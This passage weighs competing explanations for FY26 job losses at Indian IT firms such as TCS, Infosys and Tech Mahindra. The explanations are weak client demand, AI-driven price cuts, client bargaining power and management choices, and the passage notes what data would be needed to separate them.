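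ICRA gives more weight to weak demand and attributes slow growth in FY26 to economic conditions that led clients to postpone spending. Weak demand explains the timing of the first job losses and the different results at TCS and Infosys well. It explains Tech Mahindra less well, because the firm's staff shrank while its revenue grew by 7.2 per cent. India's technology exports also rose by 13.3 per cent in FY26, so demand was not weak everywhere. Some of the weakness in the firms' revenue is also a result of AI-related price cuts.

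Other explanations combine AI with the wider economy. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, cited both "a macro element" and "an AI element" in discussing hiring. Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* adds that bargaining power has shifted to clients, who are consolidating suppliers and demanding lower prices. That would let clients claim savings from AI faster than suppliers could replace the lost revenue.

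A combination of causes fits more of the evidence but is harder to disprove, because almost any change in headcount is compatible with some mix of them. It also explains little of the difference between firms unless it includes management decisions, such as Tech Mahindra's drive for higher margins. To estimate each cause's share of the loss, researchers would need to know how many hours the same kinds of contract required before and after the firms adopted AI, and how much of the money clients spent on new AI work would otherwise have gone to something else.
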